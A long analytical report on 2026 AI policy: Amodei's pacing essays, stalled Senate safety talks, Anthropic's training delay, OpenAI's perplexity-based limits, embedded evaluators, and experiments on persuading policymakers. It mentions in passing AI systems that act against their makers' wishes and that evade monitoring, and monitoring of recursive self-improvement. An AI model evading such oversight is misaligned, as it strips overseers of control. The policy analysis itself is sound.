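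A hotline also does less than Amodei asked for. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Washington could use the hotline to explain that nobody had ordered an attack, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But it does not limit how fast either country develops AI or let either side inspect the other's data centres, which would be the difficult parts of coordinated pacing.

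Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety and also to keep American chips away from it. Chinese leaders could refuse to slow down for a country that is trying to hold them back, but the two aims can be compatible. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades, and the two superpowers still signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons.

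Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. Bauschard asked which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would have to be, and why it should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. He also saw a contradiction in assuming that the United States would control its own AI if AI becomes powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant and may escape human control.

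Amodei can partly answer the last question, because his plan would use the time gained from the American lead to make AI controllable. But this assumes that the leading country would use its lead that way, which the signatories of the accord did not promise.

### The Senate bill that came first

Two days before the essay was published, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were already negotiating the bill, so the essay cannot have prompted their work.

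Rozen learned the main terms from Senate aides and a lobbyist. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could not enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. These terms were still under negotiation, and the senators had published no text.

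These terms are closer to the testing law that Amodei proposed in June than to his September essay, and the June proposal appeared early enough to have influenced the draft. But the idea could also have come from other sources. SB 1047 had included a duty of reasonable care two years earlier, and in September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would have required developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Senators had also seen, in the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models in June, how such a power worked without clear legal limits.

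The senators' public statements also do not mention AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, which worried Amodei most in September, or a limit on the pace of development. In both statements, the danger is people misusing AI. Cruz wrote of "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, wanted the national laboratories to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons.

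In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) identified who would run the safety tests as the main dispute. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Amodei had been open to either public or private assessors in June, and in September he named METR as a suitable evaluator. Neither essay gave a reason that might have helped settle the dispute in favor of one arrangement.

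### Why the talks stalled

The essay did not speed up the negotiations. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, had already reported on 11 September that senators disagreed about how far to go. Time was also short, because the House would be in session for only one week before the elections on 3 November, and the Senate for about three. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

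Members of Congress gave AI more attention in the days after the essay. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Hawley and Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. On 16 September, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The advocacy group ARI (2026) published the letter.

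The coalition gave the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as its reasons, and did not mention Amodei. It did mention "recent voluntary commitments to transparency" by leading labs, which probably included Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators. It called these commitments a step forward but insufficient, because the companies set their limits. So Anthropic's promise may have served mainly as an example of why a law was necessary.

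That same day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance of action before the elections was essentially gone. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz as saying there was still no bipartisan agreement and any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the elections and the start of the new Congress.

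Their article appeared early that morning, before the White House lunch, so the accord did not cause the standstill. Still, the accord may have made the delay easier to justify, because senators who disliked the bill could now say the companies had already agreed to police themselves.

The summer's incidents had opened what Kingdon calls a policy window, and by September both Amodei and the senators had proposals ready. The window closed because the senators could not agree on who should run the tests, and persuading more people that AI was dangerous would not have settled that disagreement.

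### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic was also drafting a federal bill, and the draft leaked in October. It set thresholds for its requirements and limited what states could do, although Amodei had argued against a ban on state regulation in a 2025 article. He later said that the draft went too far and that he had not read it.

If that is right, Amodei's essays were a less reliable guide to Anthropic's lobbying than before. The drafts that a company's policy staff prepare may matter more than its chief executive's essays, because a senator's aide can copy a clause from a draft into a bill, while an essay's proposals still have to be turned into legal language. A sceptic could suspect that Amodei disowned the text only because it had become public. His record from 2025 makes the innocent explanation more credible, but he was still responsible for knowing what his company was proposing to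 Congress on the subject he argued about most in public.

The leaked draft's federal limits on state law were also similar to limits in the Senate negotiators' own bill. The negotiators had included them probably because Republicans and much of the industry wanted them in return for federal rules. Anthropic may have been drafting something it thought could pass.

### The five principles of November

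In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out what he thought a federal law should contain. The same day, Anthropic announced voluntary steps, including delaying its next large training run.

The first principle is to make companies assess the risks of their models, which Anthropic had long supported and California already requires in part. The second is testing and auditing. The third would legally require the embedded evaluators from September. The fourth is a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". The fifth is pacing the frontier more generally. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

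| Subject | Senate draft, September | Amodei's sequel, November |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' duties | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Assess risks; remain liable for failing to take reasonable care |
| Outside checks | Tests, but no agreement on who runs them | Tests, audits and embedded evaluators |
| Pace of development | No limit in the reported terms | A speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier |
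| State laws | Blocked for certain catastrophic risks | Mostly free to be stricter than federal law |

Amodei defended state laws much more firmly than Anthropic's leaked draft had. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposed any weakening of liability, so a company that followed the new rules could still have to pay for harm if it had failed to take reasonable care.

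Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei on state AI laws and on liability. He was willing to let federal law override state rules on ordinary matters such as content labels, but not on frontier AI. He also supported the three chip bills that Amodei endorsed: MATCH and OVERWATCH, which Amodei had backed in June, and the Chip Security bill, which would help the government find out where exported chips end up.

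Mowshowitz was less convinced by the reasoning behind the principles. Amodei believes that careful companies can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz thought Amodei had asserted this without arguing for it. Amodei also believes that Anthropic raises standards across the industry by setting an example, most effectively if it is in the lead. Mowshowitz objected that leading also makes rivals go faster, and he considered Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". That criticism is fair, but it applies to Anthropic's strategy and not to the five principles, all of which a legislator could adopt while thinking that Anthropic should never have joined the race.

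The fourth and fifth principles are the hardest to write into a statute, because limiting the speed of AI progress requires a way to measure it. On the day of the sequel, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan replied in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The two companies now publicly agree that some limit is necessary, but Congress cannot legislate one until somebody finds a better measure of capability.

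The Senate bill is not close to including one. On 7 October, eight days after the standstill, Cantwell published her own principles for a law with a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Cruz's plan left only the weeks after the elections for a committee vote, and a bill would still have to pass both chambers and be signed by a president who says the companies should police themselves. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced.

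## What AI companies changed after the calls to slow down

In November 2026, while the Senate talks were stalled, Anthropic announced that it had begun to slow down on its own, and OpenAI proposed shared limits for all frontier labs. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki had called for similar steps in September, but both men help run these companies, so their essays may only have announced the companies' plans.

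### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei believes that one company's caution can spread to its competitors, and calls this the "Race to the Top". In the November sequel to his pacing essay, he explained how it is supposed to work. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can copy. It also adopts responsible practices that lead some job candidates to choose it over other companies. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done this, he writes, "other companies become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

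Amodei gives no figures, and his account of recruitment refers only to "practice X". Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever the company is known for, so its rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about it.

The spread of safety frameworks is the best older evidence for the theory. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. But the evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, had been promoting such policies, and the British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Either effort could explain much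 of the copying, even if recruits and customers had no influence. Companies can also follow each other in weakening safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Jan Leike's move to Anthropic shows how hard it is to test the theory. Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Eleven days after making that complaint, he announced that he was joining Anthropic, and OpenAI announced a new board committee on safety the same day. The committee may have been a response to his public criticism, but OpenAI would have had the same reason to create it if he had retired instead of joining Anthropic.

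The clearest recent example is the release of internal data on model progress, first by OpenAI and then by Anthropic. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published data on how quickly OpenAI's models were improving (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026), although this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. He cited the urgency of shared safety measures as his reason and linked to Amodei's September essay. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked him in a post, writing "More than Anthropic did!" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Twelve days later, Kaplan released Anthropic's equivalent data, saying he was "responding in kind" (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

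In this case, a responsible practice spread between rivals within two weeks, and public comparison may have helped. Pachocki's link is unusually direct evidence that a rival had Amodei's essay in mind. However, Pachocki had called for coordination six days before the essay appeared, so he did not get that idea from it. Publishing a graph also costs a company much less than delaying a product.

### What Anthropic announced

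Anthropic described four changes in its own conduct.

| Step | What Anthropic announced | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Work with outside evaluators has begun | No law guarantees their access |
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model moved from November to January, at least six weeks | Other research continues |
| Waiting period | 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | An experiment, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law |
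| Release | No general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Anthropic judges when the filters are good enough |

The embedded evaluators have the clearest connection to an essay, because Amodei promised them in September. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they will come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They will monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The evaluators could also confirm that a company has postponed a training run, which outsiders cannot easily check.

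*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full the passage in which Amodei explained the delay. He said Anthropic had decided, without any incident prompting it, that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company had at the time. Roger Dearnaley commented below the post that Anthropic had also given up some capabilities work by moving a significant number of researchers to alignment and safety.

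The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement by giving people time to study a model before it affects its successor. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will apply the 14-day wait to future frontier models.

### How much time the delay gains

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of that time (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Its forecasters used their own simulation of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up AI research, to compare when AI reaches certain abilities with and without the delay. The inputs are very uncertain, so the forecasters report the median of a wide range of results.

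The estimate is low mainly because the delay postpones one training run but not research. Anthropic's staff and existing models can spend the six weeks improving the methods for that run, so the model they start training in January may be better than the one they would have started in November. A waiting period would interfere more directly with using AI to improve AI, and it has a larger effect in the simulation.

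| Waiting period | Delay until AI matches top human AI researchers | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

For all these figures, the project assumed that the waiting period would apply throughout the years when AI is taking over research. It also generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. The first row shows what a 14-day wait could achieve, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

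Nobody can yet check the simulation against events. If large training runs matter more to progress than they do in the simulation, postponing one could gain more time. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The estimate also does not measure how much Anthropic's security and alignment improve during the delay, which was the company's stated reason for waiting.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a company could give up much of its lead and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives, especially if its competitors carry on. Lifland and his colleagues would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because they think making superintelligence safe will take many years.

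### The dropped commitments and the share sale

Anthropic had also become freer to keep going. Its 2023 policy required it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it weakened the policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to the Center for AI Safety's account in *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026). Nine months later it delayed a training run anyway. The delay shows that Anthropic is still willing to wait, but under the old commitment outsiders knew in advance when the company would have to stop and had grounds to complain if it did not.

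Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would achieve little. According to Stephen Downes's comment on Amodei's September essay, the company says a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. The AI Futures Project's estimate gives this argument some support. But if the argument is right, Anthropic's own six-week delay is useful mostly for the security work done in that time and as an example to competitors.

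Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day. The share sale gave Anthropic more money to train models and many new shareholders who expect growth, although the company had warned them in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against profit, but shareholders can still put pressure on them by selling.

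Nolan also reports that on the day trading began, more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. They included Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September. Former employees and others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

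On 30 November, hours after Amodei's sequel appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that frontier labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, but labs would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They wrote that they would rather "never build superintelligence" than give up that control (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

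Landymore mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of AI as if somebody else ran OpenAI. Under a shared limit, no company would fall behind by slowing down, as it might if it acted alone. But a company that will slow down only if its competitors do can wait indefinitely for them to agree.

Pachocki had described the measure behind the proposal eight days earlier, so the plan was not improvised in reply to Amodei's sequel. He suggested basing the limits on perplexity and other measurements. Labs would not pass a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He did not say where the first limit should be.

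Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that it gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

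loss = −(ln 1/2 + ln 1/4 + ln 1/8) / 3 ≈ 1.39

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. A lower loss means that a model predicts the text better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. The faster rate is based on less than a year of data and may not last.

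Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model in that range would typically give the right token a probability of about one half. Models would take about 11 months to cross this 0.02-wide range at the earlier rate of progress, but only about seven weeks at the recent rate. A limit would therefore have to be precise, and labs would have to agree on it quickly.

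Davidmanheim also points out that labs divide text into tokens differently. If a model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, it gives the whole word the same probability, but its perplexity is 2. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem closer to a limit than they were. Labs could avoid this particular problem by measuring the loss per character on the same text.

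According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki himself named this difficulty and three others: perplexity does not show what a dangerous model can do, it misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues still thought a limit on perplexity would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down. They worried that companies could cheat. For example, an extremely capable model built without using the letter Z would be bad at predicting ordinary text that contains it.

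### Jared Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Kaplan welcomed the proposal but gave three reasons not to rely on pretraining loss. The most important was that this measure ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for good results. He compared OpenAI's models on an overall capability score. The figures below come from *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

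| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. This is a strong objection to using loss alone, because it concerns real models whose loss OpenAI disclosed.

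Kaplan also argued that companies could change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought more likely to make models act in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training and had evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes that companies could also use the time before a limit rose to find better training methods.

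Kaplan would track loss but also measure the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already called for "other measurements" besides perplexity, so the two disagree less than the exchange might suggest. An agreement based on four measures would be harder to get around than one based on a single number, but it would also be harder to write because the companies would have more to argue about.

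### Can evaluators inside a company stay independent?

Soon after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in an essay, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals had "the vague shape of a good idea" but did not work in detail. He argued that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose severe penalties.

Karpf then considered what would happen without such a requirement. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earned that much, their pay might have to come from people with a stake in Anthropic. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work alongside its staff, many would eventually apply to join the company, which would give them a reason not to offend it. He compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with the energy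 company Enron, whose misleading accounts Andersen approved. He also quoted the blogger SE Gyges, who considers METR understaffed and not truly independent, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has there.

The Enron comparison is partly unfair to METR. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, whereas METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. METR has also published embarrassing findings about OpenAI's agents. But Karpf's point about careers applies even if the labs don't pay METR, because few people have the necessary skills and the labs employ many of them.

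Giving evaluators the legal authority that Karpf wants would help but would not be enough. The supervisors whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed inside large banks had all of that authority, but in 2009 the finance professor David Beim found that they had been too deferential to the bankers before the financial crisis. Rules on pay and on moving between jobs would also be necessary. After Enron, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required some of them to wait a year before taking senior financial jobs there.

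If Congress passes it, the law on embedded evaluators that Amodei requested in November would address Gyges's complaint that Anthropic could send METR away. Using several organisations should also make Anthropic less dependent on METR. Neither change would stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at the company.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a large group of public figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The Center had organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI that Amodei signed.

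The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. People who want to pause AI signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig had jointly supported SB 1047. Lessig signed the statement, but the names displayed on its website do not include the other three.

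According to Constantin, the Center made three charges against Anthropic. The first was that the company warns about recursive self-improvement while promoting it to investors as an advantage. This is the hardest charge for Anthropic to answer. Amodei admits that leading the field also accelerates it, but says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The second charge concerned the dropped pause commitments. The third, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, is only partly fair. The company asked California to soften SB 1047, but it then gave the amended bill cautious support and later endorsed SB 53.

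Such a broad coalition is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond its competitors. But the signatories disagree about whether AI should go faster or slower, so they could not tell the company what to do differently. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Nolan's article does not show how many researchers share this view.

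An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Nolan's article that the company had sought a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision, which does not answer the complaint about the pause commitments. Amodei announced the four steps 12 days after the statement. But Anthropic had originally planned to start the training run in November, so it may have decided on the delay before the statement appeared. The criticism more likely affected how Amodei defended the company. In the sequel, he denied that the Race to the Top meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

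## What experiments show about written argument and policymakers

The cases so far lack a comparison group, which experimenters can create by choosing at random who receives a text. Their results suggest that written arguments change readers' minds, including those of people who work in politics. But the experiments used much shorter texts than most of the essays, and most ended well before any decision.

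### Newspaper opinion articles

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) ran the most relevant experiment on opinion writing, reported in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. They used five libertarian articles published in national outlets, on rail spending, climate change, a flat income tax, veterans' healthcare and Wall Street. They randomly assigned 3,571 online workers to read one article or none, then asked everyone the same questions about all five subjects. They repeated the experiment, without the climate article, on 2,181 "elites", including congressional staff, state policymakers, journalists, academics and bankers.

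*Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* reports that reading an article moved the online workers towards its author's position by an average of 0.52 standard deviations, and the elites by 0.28. An effect the size of the online workers' would raise agreement with the author from 50% to about 70%. Among the elites, reading raised agreement by 12 percentage points. The articles hardly changed opinions on other subjects, so readers were probably responding to the arguments and not just becoming more libertarian. Democrats moved less than Republicans, but in the same direction.

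About half of the effect was gone after ten days. Among the online workers, the rest remained after 30 days. The researchers did not question the elites after the tenth day, so nobody knows whether the effect on them lasted as long.

The Wall Street article shifted the elites' views by 0.57 standard deviations, but the flat-tax article shifted them by only 0.10, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Political professionals may have had firmer opinions about taxes. If so, essays on AI may have persuaded officials more easily in 2023, when few had a settled position, than in 2026.

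Only about 7% of the elites the researchers contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually willing to consider an argument. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, covered all payments to participants and employed two of the three researchers, and its scholars had written four of the five articles. However, it let the researchers publish whatever they found, and the effects are large enough that bias is unlikely to explain them all.

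A bigger problem is that the researchers showed people an article they might have skipped in a newspaper. Coppock and colleagues accept that their estimates may therefore be an upper limit. They also describe two trials that delivered newspapers or articles to people in ordinary life. In one, Virginia residents randomly assigned to receive *The Washington Post* or *The Washington Times* differed little from other residents in their opinions about political events, though both papers increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor. In the other, only one of 17 measures of knowledge and attitudes changed significantly. Many participants may not have read what they received, and most essays also go unread.

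Amodei's 2025 article in *The New York Times* against the moratorium on state AI laws is the case most similar to these texts. It probably persuaded a fair share of the people who read it to the end, but the experiment cannot show whether any wavering senator read that far.

### Emails about AI to state legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment on how to get legislators interested in AI. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a non-partisan think tank to send about 7,300 American state legislators one of six emails each, assigned at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background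 about the think tank. The researchers recorded whether legislators clicked a link, or registered for or attended a webinar that December.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the journal article on the experiment, reports that stories increased this engagement by 34% over the control emails and expert information increased it by 28%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so they can sound larger than they are. For example, if 3% of legislators had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would bring the figure to about 4%.

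The experiment tracked clicks on links over a few weeks, so it measured only attention, the smallest kind of influence, and not legislators' opinions or votes. It is still useful for judging the essays. On this evidence, neither a story like "AI 2027" nor an argument full of calculations like "Situational Awareness" has a clear advantage in getting noticed, which casts doubt on the common assumption that a technical subject requires a technical argument. Legislators from both parties also engaged just as much with emails about ethics as with emails about economic and strategic competition, which casts doubt on the assumption that politicians respond mainly to competition. The popularity of race language in Washington therefore probably has less to do with its natural appeal to politicians than with who was using it and what they wanted, although members of Congress may differ from state legislators.

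Many legislators ignore such messages altogether. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* describes five emails about research sent in summer 2020 to roughly 3,000 state legislators who worked on health and family issues. Although the pandemic gave the legislators good reason to want such information, 46% never opened any of the emails.

A story that attracts attention can also reduce support. Five randomised trials of emails about substance use, run by researchers at Penn State, suggest that personal stories help catch lawmakers' attention (*Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*). But Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could make state legislators less supportive of childcare policies. J. D. Vance's response to "AI 2027"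 also fits this distinction between attention and support.

### Mayors who changed a policy

Few experiments have tested whether sending research to policymakers affects their use of it. Scott et al. (2023) note that there was very little such work before their own trial, which used emails to connect researchers with state legislators.

The best exception is a study of Brazilian mayors, *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). The researchers worked with an association of local governments at its 2016 convention, which 1,818 mayors in their sample attended. They invited a random 881 of these mayors to a 45-minute session. An instructor presented studies showing that reminder letters make more people pay their taxes, answered questions and handed out a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know whom the researchers had invited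 telephoned the mayors and their tax officials.

In the control group, 31.7% of municipalities were using reminder letters. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to an increase of about 21 points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so the invitation raised use of the letters by about 4 points, or about 34 of 881 municipalities.

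This is much stronger evidence than clicks on a link, because it shows mayors' governments adopting a policy, and many of them were still using it more than a year later. But reminder letters are cheap and easy for a mayor to introduce, and they offend almost nobody. A law that makes AI companies test their models has well-funded opponents and has to pass the Senate. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a plain recommendation might have worked as well as the research. If so, a trusted organisation's endorsement may matter more than the quality of the argument.

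In a second experiment, the same team asked 764 Brazilian officials, most of them mayors, to estimate how much an early-childhood programme would improve children's test scores. After seeing the result of a real study, the officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it on average, and about 28% did not change theirs. They gave more weight to studies with larger samples, though not by as much as statistical theory warrants. An essayist predicting superintelligence has no such study to offer, so an official has to rely more on the essayist's judgement and reputation.

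The experiment measured these beliefs only minutes later, and neither of the team's experiments could detect the slow change in officials' assumptions that Weiss described.

Briefings can also influence legislators voting on disputed bills. For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer gave state legislators research on randomly chosen proposals. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center about working for a caucus in a southern state and briefing about 75 legislators in person on 16 real bills. The briefings changed some legislators' positions, and the effect spread to colleagues who shared an office with them. Legislators seem to take cues from whichever colleague knows most about a bill, so an essay may need to reach only a few of them.

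Anthropic's July 2024 letter about SB 1047 is the case most like these briefings, since it also reached a legislator shortly before a decision. But unlike Zelizer and the Brazilian researchers, Anthropic had bargaining power as well as information.

### Catastrophic warnings and present harms

Critics of the essays often argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online survey experiments. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of present harm such as discrimination and misinformation, or as beneficial, and asked how much various risks worried them. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually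 Complements Not Substitutes*.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. According to a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism. But the surveys tested only brief exposure to headlines, so they do not show what years of such headlines might do. They also measured public worry, and a person can worry about many more things at once than a legislature can take up. In summer 2026, Ted Cruz put child safety ahead of the Senate's AI safety bill. Critics fear that catastrophic risks will displace present harms, and here the reverse happened. The case still shows that the two can compete for officials'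 time, even if they do not compete for the public's concern.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and research groups and a communications agency, draw on similar evidence to argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They say this is partly because people are reluctant to think about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They also say that concern about AI rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Both studies may be right, because a warning can increase worry without leading anyone to act on it. Essayists who want voters to put pressure on Congress might therefore do better to write about employment, although Amodei and Altman have both done so at length and Congress has passed none of their main proposals on the subject.

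### Famous authors with a stake in AI

None of these experiments tested a warning from someone who makes money from AI. Some readers may find an executive's warning more credible because it could hurt their business, while others may see it as advertising. Among politicians, Rishi Sunak reacted in the first way and David Sacks in the second.

An experiment from April 2025 provides partial evidence on whether authorship affects persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* tested AI-written messages about American public policy on 1,601 people. Some participants read that the message came from an expert AI model, others read that it came from a human policy expert, and the rest saw no author. The messages moved support for a policy by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference.

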